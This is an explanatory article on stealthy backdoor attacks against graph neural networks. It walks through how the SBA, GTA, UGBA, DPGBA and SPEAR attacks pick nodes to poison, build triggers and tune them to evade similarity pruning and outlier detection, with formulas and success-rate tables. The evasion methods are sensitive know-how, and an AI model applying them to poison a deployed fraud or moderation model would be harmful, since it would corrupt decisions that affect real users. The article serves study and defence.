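# Stealthy backdoor attacks on graph neural networks and how well pruning defends against them

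## How a backdoor enters a graph neural network and how it is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, users who follow one another, or accounts that send one another money. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a small part of the training data so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) traces backdoors in GNNs to two attacks published in 2021.

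An attacker can add a trigger to a node in a graph by attaching new neighbours to it, without changing the node's own features. This works because a GNN's prediction for a node depends partly on its neighbours. Adding a trigger to a photograph requires altering the photograph itself.

### What the model computes

A graph here consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In Cora, a small citation network used throughout this literature, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the features record which of 1,433 words the paper contains. Node classification means assigning every node to one of a fixed set of classes (seven research topics in Cora), given labels for only some of them.

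Neighbours carry a lot of information about a node's class. On OGB-arxiv, a much larger graph of computer-science papers, *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) reports 55.5% test accuracy for a plain neural network that uses only each paper's own features, and 71.7% for a graph convolutional network (GCN) that also uses the citations.

The GCN is the design of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, and most backdoor papers start from it. In each layer, every node swaps its current numbers for a weighted blend of its own and its neighbours', and the model multiplies the result by weights it has learned. Researchers call this message passing. Two layers give

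$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

where $X$ holds the features, one row per node, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the learned weights. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into class probabilities. The matrix $\hat{A}$ does the blending. Its entry for two connected nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of edges plus one, the extra one being a link from the node to itself. Because the blending happens twice, information travels two edges. A trigger therefore changes the numbers computed for the node it hangs on and also for that node's other neighbours.

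A small example shows how much leverage one neighbour has. Take a node with a single feature of value 0.2 and four neighbours with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and use a plain average in place of the GCN's weights. The five values add up to 1.0, so the average is 0.2. Suppose the model puts a node in class B when this average exceeds 0.5. Now attach a fifth neighbour with the value 3.0:

$$\frac{1.0 + 3.0}{6} \approx 0.67$$

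The node moves to class B, though its feature and its four old edges are unchanged. Any trigger value above 2.0 would have moved it. A node with forty neighbours, all at 0.2 like itself, is harder to move, because the same trigger raises its average only to 0.27. The attacker would need a value above 12.8. The GCN's real weights help the attacker somewhat, since a trigger node whose only edge leads to the node under attack gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{6 \times 2}$, about 0.29, while an ordinary neighbour with four edges gets about 0.18.

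The example starts with the boundary already at 0.5. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates that boundary by putting false labels in the training data.

### The attack and the attacker

The attacker chooses a small set of training nodes to poison and a target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to every node with a trigger. The attacker attaches a trigger, usually a few new nodes with chosen features and edges, to each poisoned node and labels that node with the target class, whatever its true class. The attack budget limits the number of poisoned nodes, and a separate limit, often three, applies to the number of nodes in each trigger. The model's owner then trains on the tampered graph. The poisoned nodes may have little in common except the trigger, so the easiest way for the model to fit their labels is to associate the trigger with the target class. The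 attacker can then attach a trigger to a new node and expect the model to misclassify it as the target class.

The number of nodes an attacker must poison depends heavily on the trigger. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested one of the two 2021 attacks on OGB-arxiv. The attack sent 37% of triggered test nodes to the target class with 80 poisoned nodes, 83% with 800, and 95% with 2,400. Poisoning more nodes also increases the risk that the owner will notice.

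Dai and colleagues illustrate the attack with fake accounts on a social network. For example, a platform might train a GNN to spot malicious users and take many of its labels from user reports. An attacker creates fake accounts with carefully chosen profiles, links three of them to each of a few dozen ordinary users, and reports those users as malicious. The platform then trains its model on this data. Months later, the attacker links three more fake accounts to a rival who has just joined, and the model flags the rival. The attacker does not need access to the rival's account or the platform's code.

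Most papers assume roughly the same attacker. In Dai and colleagues' version, the attacker can see the training graph, may add triggers and labels up to the budget before training starts, and may attach a trigger to any node under attack afterwards. The attacker does not know the architecture of the victim's model, and so designs the triggers on a surrogate model, typically a two-layer GCN, hoping they will also work on the victim's. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, triggers designed on a GCN also worked against GraphSAGE and GAT, two GNN designs that combine neighbours differently. Without a defence, the models assigned more than 90% of triggered nodes to the target class on every dataset.

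Papers name this threat model inconsistently. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) calls an attacker who sees the training graph but not the architecture gray-box, while *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) uses black-box for the same ignorance of the architecture. Judging a claim about a defence therefore requires knowing what the attacker can see and change, and equally what the defender can. Pan and Chen's defender has only the poisoned graph and does not know the type of attack, the poisoned nodes or the target class, which seems close to a real owner's position.

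The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker can set labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that Twitter stores its fake-account labels in a well-protected back-end system that attackers can't reach. They study clean-label attacks, in which the attacker may attach triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the target class. Existing attacks work much less well under that rule. Of the four they tested on PubMed, another citation network, the best sent about 71% of triggered nodes to the target class, and raising the number of poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 barely helped. The model can classify a correctly labelled node from its ordinary neighbours, so it need not rely much on the trigger. The usual threat model therefore suits a platform that relies on user reports for labels much better than one that employs experts. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable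 Subgraph Triggers* (2025) also lists the need for training data and labels among the limits of current attacks.

Graph classification is the other common setting. The model gives one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule, and the attacker inserts the trigger into some of the training graphs. Success rates in this setting are calculated over graphs instead of nodes, so they do not apply to node classification.

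The evidence on both settings comes from benchmark experiments, and there appears to be no documented case of a graph backdoor in a deployed system. There is also little research on the applications most likely to attract an attacker. Choi, Kim and Whang noted in 2025 that few studies had examined attacks on GNN-based fraud detectors, and their own work simulates fraud gangs. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that deployed systems are safe, because a working backdoor leaves ordinary predictions intact and gives the owner little reason to look for it.

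### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test nodes that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, and a defender wants to lower the ASR without losing clean accuracy.

Nearly all recent tests are inductive, meaning that the nodes to be classified were not in the training graph. The tester masks out the test nodes and their edges during training, as *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes. In the transductive setting, by contrast, the model trains on the complete graph and only the test labels are hidden. The inductive setting suits a platform that keeps gaining users, and it prevents the attacker from seeing the target nodes in advance.

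The protocol of Dai and colleagues has become the common one:

1. Hold out a random 20% of the nodes. The other 80% form the training graph, in which only a small part of the nodes have labels.
2. Let the attacker poison the training graph within the budget.
3. Apply the defence, if there is one, and train the model.
4. Attach triggers to half of the held-out nodes and compute the ASR on them.
5. Leave the other half alone and compute clean accuracy on it.

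On Cora this leaves about 270 nodes per measurement, so one node changes the ASR by almost 0.4 percentage points in a single run. Dai and colleagues ran each attack five times on each of three architectures and averaged the fifteen results. Even a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero, because a triggered node that truly belongs to the target class counts as a success for the attacker unless the tester leaves such nodes out.

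Four datasets recur. Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks. In Flickr, nodes are images, and edges connect images that share a property, such as where they were taken. The last two columns show how many poisoned nodes Dai and colleagues (2023) and Pan and Chen (2026) allowed.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Budget, 2023 | Budget, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 10 | 40 |
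| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 40 | 160 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 80 | 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 160 | 565 |

The edge count for Flickr, which goes back to *GraphSAINT* (2019), includes every edge twice. *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (2022) lists 449,878, with each edge included once. Both backdoor papers list 1,443 features for Cora, while Kipf and Welling list 1,433. The 1,443 looks like a misprint in one paper that was copied into the other.

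The budgets are a tiny share of all nodes but a larger share of the labelled ones. For example, 160 nodes out of 169,343 is less than 0.1%. But only about a tenth of the nodes have labels in the 2023 set-up, so on Cora there are ten poisoned nodes to only two or three hundred clean labelled ones. The budgets also grew fourfold on Cora and PubMed between the two papers, which alone is a reason not to compare ASRs across them.

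Without a defence, current attacks almost always succeed. Pan and Chen tested four of them on an ordinary GCN, and the ASR ranged from 92.7% to 100% across the four datasets. Clean accuracy hardly changes. Dai and colleagues found that their own attack lowered it by at most 1.4 percentage points compared with training on an untouched graph, and on Cora and PubMed the poisoned models scored slightly higher. An owner who checks only clean accuracy would see nothing wrong. Flickr is a hard dataset, so a clean accuracy of around 45% there does not indicate an attack. The best model in the comparison in *GraphSAINT* reached 51%.

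### How alike neighbours are

Several defences look for neighbours that do not belong together, and for that they need a measure of likeness. Cosine similarity compares two lists of features by direction. One multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists taken as vectors. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for nothing in common and negative for opposed directions. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or the same class, and its simplest measure, edge homophily, is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Take two papers with the word lists $a = (1,1,0)$ and $b = (1,0,1)$, and a graph in which four of five edges join papers on the same topic:

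$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

$$\text{edge homophily} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

Cosine similarity ignores the size of the feature vectors, so multiplying every entry of $b$ by ten leaves its similarity to $a$ at 0.5. The trigger neighbour in the earlier example, with its single feature of 3.0, has a similarity of 1 to the node it attacks, so a test based on cosine similarity would not flag it. The attacker often cannot use size, however, because many pipelines rescale each node's features before training, as Kipf and Welling did. The trigger then has to rely on which features it has, which cosine similarity can detect.

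Linked nodes in a graph can often share a class without having similar features. Cora and PubMed are strongly homophilous by class, at 0.81 and 0.80 in *GraphIP-Bench* (2026). OGB-arxiv is lower, at 0.70 in the same paper and 0.66 in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021), which uses a version of the graph with many more edges. The order is reversed for features. Pan and Chen computed the cosine similarity between each clean node and its combined neighbours and found averages of 0.18 on Cora, 0.26 on PubMed, 0.32 on Flickr and 0.83 on OGB-arxiv. This is probably because the datasets represent papers differently. Two Cora papers on the same topic may share only a few of 1,433 words, whereas each OGB-arxiv paper is represented by an average of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning), and these averages tend to be similar. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore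 ordinary on Cora but very low on OGB-arxiv.

Triggers designed only to make the attack succeed stand out on this measure. For the 2021 attack described above, which needed 2,400 poisoned nodes, Pan and Chen found that the average similarity between trigger nodes and their neighbours was −0.12 on Cora and −0.10 on OGB-arxiv, far below that of clean nodes in either graph.

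## Triggers that resemble the nodes they attach to

Later papers use the two backdoor attacks of 2021, SBA and GTA, as baselines, though in versions that differ considerably from the originals. Both attacks leave visible traces in the graph. UGBA, the 2023 attack by Dai and colleagues, tries to remove those traces.

### SBA and GTA

SBA, introduced in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), targets graph classification. The attacker chooses a number of trigger nodes and a density, then draws a random subgraph in which each pair of nodes has an edge with that probability. To poison a training graph, the attacker picks the same number of nodes in it at random, replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger, and changes the graph's label. In one test dataset, taken from Twitter, each graph was a single user's circle of contacts, and the task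 was to spot fake accounts. With 5% of the training graphs poisoned, the model gave the target label to 82% of triggered graphs, while a clean model gave it to 19% of graphs without a trigger. The attack still succeeded on 81% of triggered graphs when the attacker drew a new random subgraph of the same size and density each time instead of reusing one trigger, probably because small dense subgraphs look much alike.

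Zhang, Jia and colleagues also ran into a problem that every later attack has had to deal with. A graph neural network learns a rare pattern easily, but a defender can look for rare patterns too. They avoided complete subgraphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, because a defender could search for them. But the attack worked less well when they generated triggers with two models that imitate natural networks, and its success also dipped when the trigger had the same density as the graphs around it.

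*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) presents GTA, an attack that uses a small neural network, the generator, to make a different trigger for each input. The generator encodes the nodes that the trigger will replace and their surroundings, then uses the encodings to compute new features and edges. In the original attack, the attacker publishes a tampered pre-trained model and waits for a victim to fine-tune it, rather than poisoning anyone's data. In two node-classification tests, GTA caused the model to assign 89.7% of the nodes within reach of a trigger to the target class on a graph of Bitcoin transactions, and 69.1% on a graph of Facebook pages. The better of two versions that used one trigger for all inputs reached 68.6% and 59.6%. Xi and colleagues suspected that GTA did worse on Facebook because every feature there is either 0 or 1, which gives the generator fewer values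 to choose from.

Dai and colleagues rebuilt both attacks for data poisoning in node classification, and theirs are the versions that matter for the rest of this literature. The attacker attaches three new nodes to each of a set of randomly chosen training nodes. SBA now has two variants. SBA-Samp copies the features of random real nodes onto the trigger nodes, and SBA-Gen draws features from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes. GTA keeps its generator, which trains only to make the attack succeed. Against a GraphSAGE model on OGB-arxiv, the ASRs (%) were:

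| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 37.4 |
| 240 | 1.7 | 18.1 | 62.4 |
| 400 | 10.8 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| 800 | 34.5 | 54.3 | 82.7 |
| 2,400 | 75.5 | 85.9 | 94.8 |

Only about a tenth of the nodes have labels, so 2,400 poisoned nodes would mean roughly one false label for every six or seven true ones. An owner who spot-checked a few dozen labels would probably find some false ones. The two SBA figures in the last row are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 61.0% and 70.8% for what should be the same experiment. The GTA figure is 94.8% in both tables.

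The triggers are also unlike the nodes they attach to. GTA's generator isn't trained to make a trigger node similar to its neighbour, and GTA is the attack for which Pan and Chen found negative average similarities. SBA-Samp uses the features of real nodes but chooses those nodes at random, so a cryptography paper may cite three papers with the features of robotics papers. Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes, a defence covered in a later section, removes most of these triggers.

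### Choosing the nodes to poison

UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) addresses each weakness. It chooses which nodes to poison carefully so that it needs fewer of them. Dai and colleagues argue that random choice wastes part of the budget, for example by poisoning several nearly identical nodes. They reason that if a model assigns typical nodes to the target class once they carry a trigger, it will probably do the same with other nodes.

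The attacker first trains a GCN on the clean graph and takes its internal representation of each node, a list of numbers that reflects both the node's features and its surroundings. Then, for every class except the target class, the attacker sorts the unlabelled nodes that the GCN assigns to that class into $K$ groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each node gets a score:

$$m(v_i) = \lVert h_i - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i)$$

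Here $h_i$ is the node's representation, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster, $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of edges, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is small for typical nodes. The second penalises well-connected nodes, because a false label on a hub spreads to many neighbours and could lower clean accuracy enough for the owner to notice.

The attacker should therefore want low scores. Yet the paper's instruction is to take the nodes with the *highest* scores in each cluster. This is almost certainly a slip. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05, and compare two made-up nodes:

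- A typical node at distance 0.5 from the centre, with 4 edges, scores $0.5 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.7$.
- An unusual node at distance 3.0, with 60 edges, scores $3.0 + 0.05 \times 60 = 6.0$.

Taking the highest score selects the unusual hub, which is the node that the paper's argument rules out. The wording appears in both the main text and the appendix, and it remains in the published conference version. *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024), an attack on methods that shrink a large training graph to a small synthetic one, also uses this score with the same instruction.

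A tester who codes UGBA from the formula as printed would poison outlying hubs, and might then credit a defence with stopping an attack that was already weak. The code that Dai and colleagues released includes a folder with the selected nodes for each dataset, so a tester can compare selections before running anything.

Each cluster contributes $n = \Delta_P / ((C-1)K)$ nodes, where $\Delta_P$ is the attack budget, $C$ is the number of classes and $K$ is the number of clusters per class. On OGB-arxiv, with 160 poisoned nodes and 40 classes, four clusters per class would give about one node per cluster. Cora's budget of ten nodes must be spread over six classes, so $n$ is below one when $K$ is two or more, and an implementation has to round.

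### Making the trigger

UGBA's generator is a two-layer neural network whose only input is the features of the node under attack. It outputs features for the trigger nodes and a score for each possible edge between them. The attacker uses these scores to decide which edges to include, then links the trigger to the attacked node.

So far this resembles GTA. What UGBA adds is a penalty on dissimilar end nodes, which covers the edges inside the trigger as well as the edge that joins it to the node:

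$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v} \sum_{(a,b) \in E_v} \max\bigl(0,\; T - \cos(a,b)\bigr)$$

The inner sum runs over $E_v$, the trigger edges of node $v$. Here, cos is the cosine similarity of an edge's two end nodes, and $T$ is a threshold that the attacker sets for each dataset. The outer sum runs over all nodes in the training graph because the attacker does not yet know which nodes to attack and needs a generator that works for nearly any of them.

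Take a trigger on OGB-arxiv, where Dai and colleagues set $T$ to 0.8. Its three nodes form a chain, so there are three trigger edges. Suppose the edge to the attacked node has a similarity of 0.45, and the two edges inside the trigger have 0.70 and 0.90. The penalty is

$$\max(0, 0.35) + \max(0, 0.10) + \max(0, -0.10) = 0.35 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.45$$

The third edge is above the threshold, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but its surplus cannot make up for the weak first edge. Scoring edges separately suits the attacker because a defender who prunes edges also judges each one separately, and losing the first edge would cut off the whole trigger. Once all three edges reach 0.8, the penalty is zero and training can focus on making the attack stronger. Some edges may stay below the threshold, however, because training balances the penalty against attack success.

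Dai and colleagues set $T$ to 0.5 for Cora, PubMed and Flickr, well above the average similarities of 0.18 to 0.32 that Pan and Chen later measured between clean nodes and their combined neighbours in those datasets. The two measures are not quite the same, but a trigger node that meets the threshold often seems to resemble the node it attaches to more than the genuine neighbours do. A defence that deletes only the least similar edges cannot catch such a trigger node.

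On OGB-arxiv, the only dataset for which the paper has a histogram, the similarities of UGBA's trigger edges are in the same range as those of clean edges, as intended. GTA's trigger edges have low similarities that separate them from most clean edges.

### Training the generator against a surrogate

UGBA trains its surrogate model, a two-layer GCN, alongside the generator. Each depends on the other, because the best triggers depend on what the model has learned, and the model learns from a graph that contains the triggers. Formally:

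$$\min_{\theta_g} \; \mathcal{L}_g(\theta_s^*, \theta_g) + \beta \mathcal{L}_c(\theta_g) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_s^* = \arg\min_{\theta_s} \mathcal{L}_s(\theta_s, \theta_g)$$

The generator has weights $\theta_g$ and the surrogate has weights $\theta_s$. $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the surrogate's ordinary training error on the poisoned graph, including the false labels. $\mathcal{L}_g$ is large when the surrogate fails to put triggered nodes in the target class, and $\beta$ scales the similarity penalty.

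Solving this exactly would mean training a new surrogate after every small change to the generator. UGBA alternates instead:

1. Select the poisoned nodes and label them with the target class.
2. Attach the generator's current triggers to them, and train the surrogate for five steps on the resulting graph.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed, attach triggers to nodes across the whole training graph, and adjust the generator by one step to lower $\mathcal{L}_g + \beta \mathcal{L}_c$.
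4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the generator stops improving.
5. Generate the final triggers for the poisoned nodes, and keep the generator for attacks on new nodes.

Step 3 ignores how a change in the triggers would affect the surrogate's training, which keeps the attack's computing needs too low to deter an attacker. On OGB-arxiv, training took 41.8 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 37.7 seconds for GTA, and making a trigger for a new node took about two milliseconds.

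### Success without a defence

Dai and colleagues compared the attacks at small budgets, averaging over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. The table gives the ASR (%) when the owner uses no defence.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 34.9 | 42.5 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| PubMed | 40 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 86.6 | 92.3 |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 97.4 |
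| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 0.7 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 96.6 |

UGBA has the highest average on every dataset, but the averages for Cora and Flickr are misleading. On those two datasets, GTA did slightly better than UGBA against GCN and GraphSAGE and lost only against GAT, where its results varied greatly between runs (72.3% on Cora with a standard deviation of 27.7, and 66.2% on Flickr with a standard deviation of 34.9). On PubMed, the detailed results average to 92.2% for GTA and 97.4% for UGBA, while the paper's main table lists 86.6% and 92.3%. UGBA leads by about five points either way. Only on OGB-arxiv does UGBA have a large and consistent advantage, reaching 98.8% against GCN and 91.0% against GraphSAGE, compared with 75.2% and 55.5% for GTA.

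*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) found a similar pattern when it tested UGBA and GTA on a GCN with two more datasets and larger budgets, from 40 poisoned nodes on Cora to 565 on OGB-arxiv. The attacks were within five points of each other on five of the six datasets, but on OGB-arxiv UGBA scored 98.8% and GTA 75.3%. GTA's score is odd because Dai and colleagues found almost the same figure, 75.2%, with only 160 poisoned nodes, and in their budget test GTA improved with every increase. Still, both papers suggest that UGBA has little advantage against an undefended model except on a large graph with many classes, so most of its value to an attacker lies in getting past a defence.

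The triggers can be smaller than three nodes. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's ASR was 83.0% with one trigger node and 98.9% with two, and adding more nodes did not help.

UGBA becomes much less effective when it has more than two target classes. *Attack by Yourself* (2024) extended it to several target classes at once on Flickr, again without a defence. The ASR was 99.7% with one target class, 98.1% with two, 65.5% with three and 24.7% with all seven. Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14%. An owner worried about an attacker with many targets therefore learns little from testing against UGBA alone.

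### How much node selection helps

Dai and colleagues tested what each part of UGBA contributes by removing the parts one at a time, on PubMed and OGB-arxiv. When they selected nodes at random instead of by clustering, the ASR fell, with or without a defence, and varied much more between runs. Clustering's lower variance may matter as much to an attacker as its higher average ASR, because an attacker gets only one chance to poison a given training set. Removing the similarity penalty made the attack much less effective when the defender pruned edges and discarded the labels of the nodes they connected.

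A second comparison in the paper is weaker evidence for clustering. On PubMed, against an undefended GCN, UGBA reached 96.3% and GBAST only 55.1%. GBAST, which Sheng and colleagues published in 2021, picks poisoned nodes by their number of edges and their closeness to the rest of the graph. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to their clustering, but GBAST's triggers also differ from UGBA's, and the survey by Yang and colleagues describes GBAST as similar to SBA. GTA is a better comparison because it combines learned triggers with random node selection. It reached 92.8% in the same setting, so on PubMed learning the trigger seems to account for most of the gain, and choosing the nodes for a few points more.

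Researchers also disagree about which nodes are worth poisoning. UGBA picks typical nodes, while two attacks from 2026 pick nodes that are hard to classify. The clean-label attack of Zhang, Ma and Dai favours target-class nodes to which a clean GCN assigns a low probability of being in that class. This makes sense when the labels are true, because the rest of such a node's data supports its label only weakly, so training pushes the model to rely on the trigger.

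*Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) also uses uncertain nodes but, like UGBA, gives them false labels. The stated reason is that nodes near the boundary between classes are easier to push across. This seems to conflict with UGBA's reasoning, since the model may learn less about the trigger from a node that crosses easily than from a typical node that needs a strong push. Without a test that varies only the selection rule, it is unclear which approach is better. A defender who inspects only typical nodes, or only borderline ones, would miss some attacks.

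### What "unnoticeable" means

In UGBA, an "unnoticeable" attack is one that needs few poisoned nodes and in which each trigger edge joins nodes with similar features. The second condition is expressed as a formula. Xi and colleagues judged GTA's stealth by how much it lowered clean accuracy and, for whole graphs, how much it changed properties such as the average number of edges per node. GTA did well on these measures, but none of them compares the features of neighbouring nodes.

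Dai and colleagues did not test whether people could spot the triggers, and a person might well do so. In Cora, each feature records whether a paper contains a particular word, but UGBA's generator is not restricted to binary values, so a trigger node could have a negative value for a word. The trigger nodes also connect only to one another and to the node under attack. On a social network, they would be two or three new accounts that together have only one outside contact. Other automated tests can also detect UGBA, including tests for nodes whose features are unusual for the graph as a whole.

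Attacks on graphs whose nodes carry text must be designed with human readers more directly in mind. The generator in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* is designed to write text that influences the model's prediction and looks ordinary to a person. UGBA is not designed to make its triggers look ordinary to people, so its high ASRs don't show that a moderator who opened the fake profiles would be fooled.

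## Triggers that fit the data distribution or add no edges

UGBA's similarity penalty uses cosine similarity, so it does not depend on the length of a feature vector. Suppose an ordinary node has features (1, 2) and two possible trigger nodes have features (10, 20) and (3, 1). Their cosine similarities to the ordinary node are exactly 1 and about 0.71, respectively. With a threshold of 0.8, only (3, 1) incurs a penalty, although it lies about 2 units from the ordinary node and (10, 20) lies about 20 units away. If every other node in the graph had feature values between 0 and 3, (10, 20) would stand out in a simple plot.

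Lengthening a trigger node's feature vector also makes the trigger stronger, since a vector ten times as long as an ordinary neighbour's has ten times the influence in message passing. Dai and colleagues used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 on three datasets, which lets the trigger's vector point up to 60 degrees away from that of the node it attaches to. The attacker can then lengthen the trigger's vector to increase its perpendicular component without changing the similarity. This works only if the features are not rescaled before they reach the model.

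UGBA's generator seems to use this freedom. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, projected the features of PubMed's nodes onto two dimensions and found that the triggers of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes. They attribute UGBA's outliers to large feature values. A standard outlier detector removed the triggers of both attacks.

### DPGBA: fitting the distribution

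DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), which Zhang and Dai propose in the same paper, aims for in-distribution triggers, whose node features a detector cannot easily tell apart from those of ordinary nodes. The formal requirement for a trigger $g_i$ is

$$f_o(g_i) < \tau$$

Here $f_o$ is an outlier detector that gives each trigger an anomaly score, and $\tau$ is the score above which the owner deletes a node. In the experiments, $\tau$ is set so that 3% of the data score above it.

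The attacker does not optimise this score directly. Instead, DPGBA trains a detector of its own alongside the trigger generator, in the manner of a generative adversarial network. The detector $f_d$ outputs the probability that a node is real. Its training raises the following quantity, while the generator's training lowers it:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\bigl(1 - f_d(g)\bigr)$$

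Suppose the detector scores a real node 0.9 and a trigger 0.2. The sum is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 \approx -0.33$. If the generator then changes the trigger so that its score rises to 0.6, the sum falls to about $-1.02$. The detector trains again on the improved triggers, and the two keep training in turn until the detector can barely separate triggers from real nodes.

The set $V_s$ leaves out unusual real nodes. Every benchmark graph contains some natural outliers, and a generator could fool the detector by imitating them instead of typical nodes. The attacker therefore first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's data and tries to reconstruct it, and keeps only the nodes whose reconstruction error is about average or lower.

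These triggers are harder for the victim's model to learn. For example, if 40 poisoned nodes each have a trigger neighbour with a feature value of 3.0, which no real node has, the rule "a neighbour above 2 means the target class" fits all 40 false labels and misclassifies no clean node, so the model learns it quickly. If the trigger's value is instead 0.8, and 200 clean labelled nodes also have a neighbour near that value, most of them in other classes, a similar rule would misclassify far more clean nodes than the 40 poisoned nodes it fits. The model then has to find a subtler combination of features, or it may never learn the trigger. Zhang and Dai indeed found that the adversarial training alone gave a lower ASR than GTA or UGBA.

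DPGBA adds two things to make up for this. The loss $\mathcal{L}_E$ pulls the surrogate's internal representations of triggered nodes towards one another, to give the model a common pattern across nodes that otherwise differ. It also pulls them towards genuine members of the target class and away from other classes. The formula printed in the paper takes the logarithm of a ratio of cosine similarities, which can be negative. Such losses usually apply an exponential to each similarity first.

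The other addition weights each node in the main attack loss, $\mathcal{L}_T$, in proportion to $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the surrogate already assigns to the target class. A node with $p = 0.95$ gets a weight of 0.39 and a node with $p = 0.05$ gets 0.95, so training concentrates on nodes for which this probability is still low.

The whole procedure is:

1. Choose the poisoned nodes at random and label them with the target class.
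2. Train the surrogate for one step on the poisoned graph.
3. Train the detector for twenty steps on representative real nodes and the current triggers.
4. Adjust the generator by one step to lower $\mathcal{L}_T + \alpha \mathcal{L}_D + \beta \mathcal{L}_E$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training settles, then attach the final triggers.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the trade-off between inconspicuous triggers and a high ASR. In tests on Flickr without a defence, a higher $\alpha$ made triggers less conspicuous but lowered the ASR, while a higher $\beta$ raised the ASR. Zhang and Dai recommend an $\alpha$ of at least 1 and a $\beta$ close to $\alpha$. With tuned weights, the attack's undefended ASR is almost as high as UGBA's. Averaged over three architectures, it was between 92.6% and 96.7% on the four usual datasets, while UGBA's was between 92.5% and 98.2%. Outlier detection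 also missed most triggers.

However, a trigger node can be typical of the graph as a whole and still look out of place beside its neighbour, as SBA-Samp's trigger nodes do. Pan and Chen measured the average similarity between trigger nodes and their combined neighbours:

| Dataset | Clean nodes | UGBA triggers | DPGBA triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| PubMed | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
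| Flickr | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

DPGBA thus gives up the property that UGBA preserves. When Zhang and Dai tested DPGBA against edge pruning, they added UGBA's similarity penalty to it. "DPGBA" can therefore refer to the attack with or without the penalty, so a claim that a defence stops it is hard to interpret unless the tester specifies the version.

### SPEAR: changing features and leaving the edges alone

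All the triggers so far need new edges, which a defender can search for. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids adding edges by writing the trigger into the attacked node's own features. The attacker still gives the poisoned nodes false labels.

To choose these nodes, the attacker trains a GNN on the clean graph and computes how uncertain it is about each unlabelled node:

$$H(v) = -\sum_{c} P_v(c) \log P_v(c)$$

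$P_v(c)$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$. With three classes, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give an uncertainty of about 1.10, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. The attacker takes the same number of nodes from each predicted class, choosing the most uncertain ones. Ding and colleagues reason that the features of a confidently classified node strongly indicate its true class and would compete with the trigger. Selecting nodes this way worked better than choosing them at random, but they did not compare it with UGBA's preference for typical nodes.

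The attacker then chooses which features to change by estimating each feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here, it is the average drop in the clean model's error when the model receives that feature in addition to various subsets of the others. The trigger uses the features with the highest values, and these are the same for every node so that the model can learn the trigger's location. The trigger can change up to 2% of the features or five, whichever is larger. This is about 28 of Cora's 1,433 features, 10 of PubMed's 500 and 5 of OGB-arxiv's 128.

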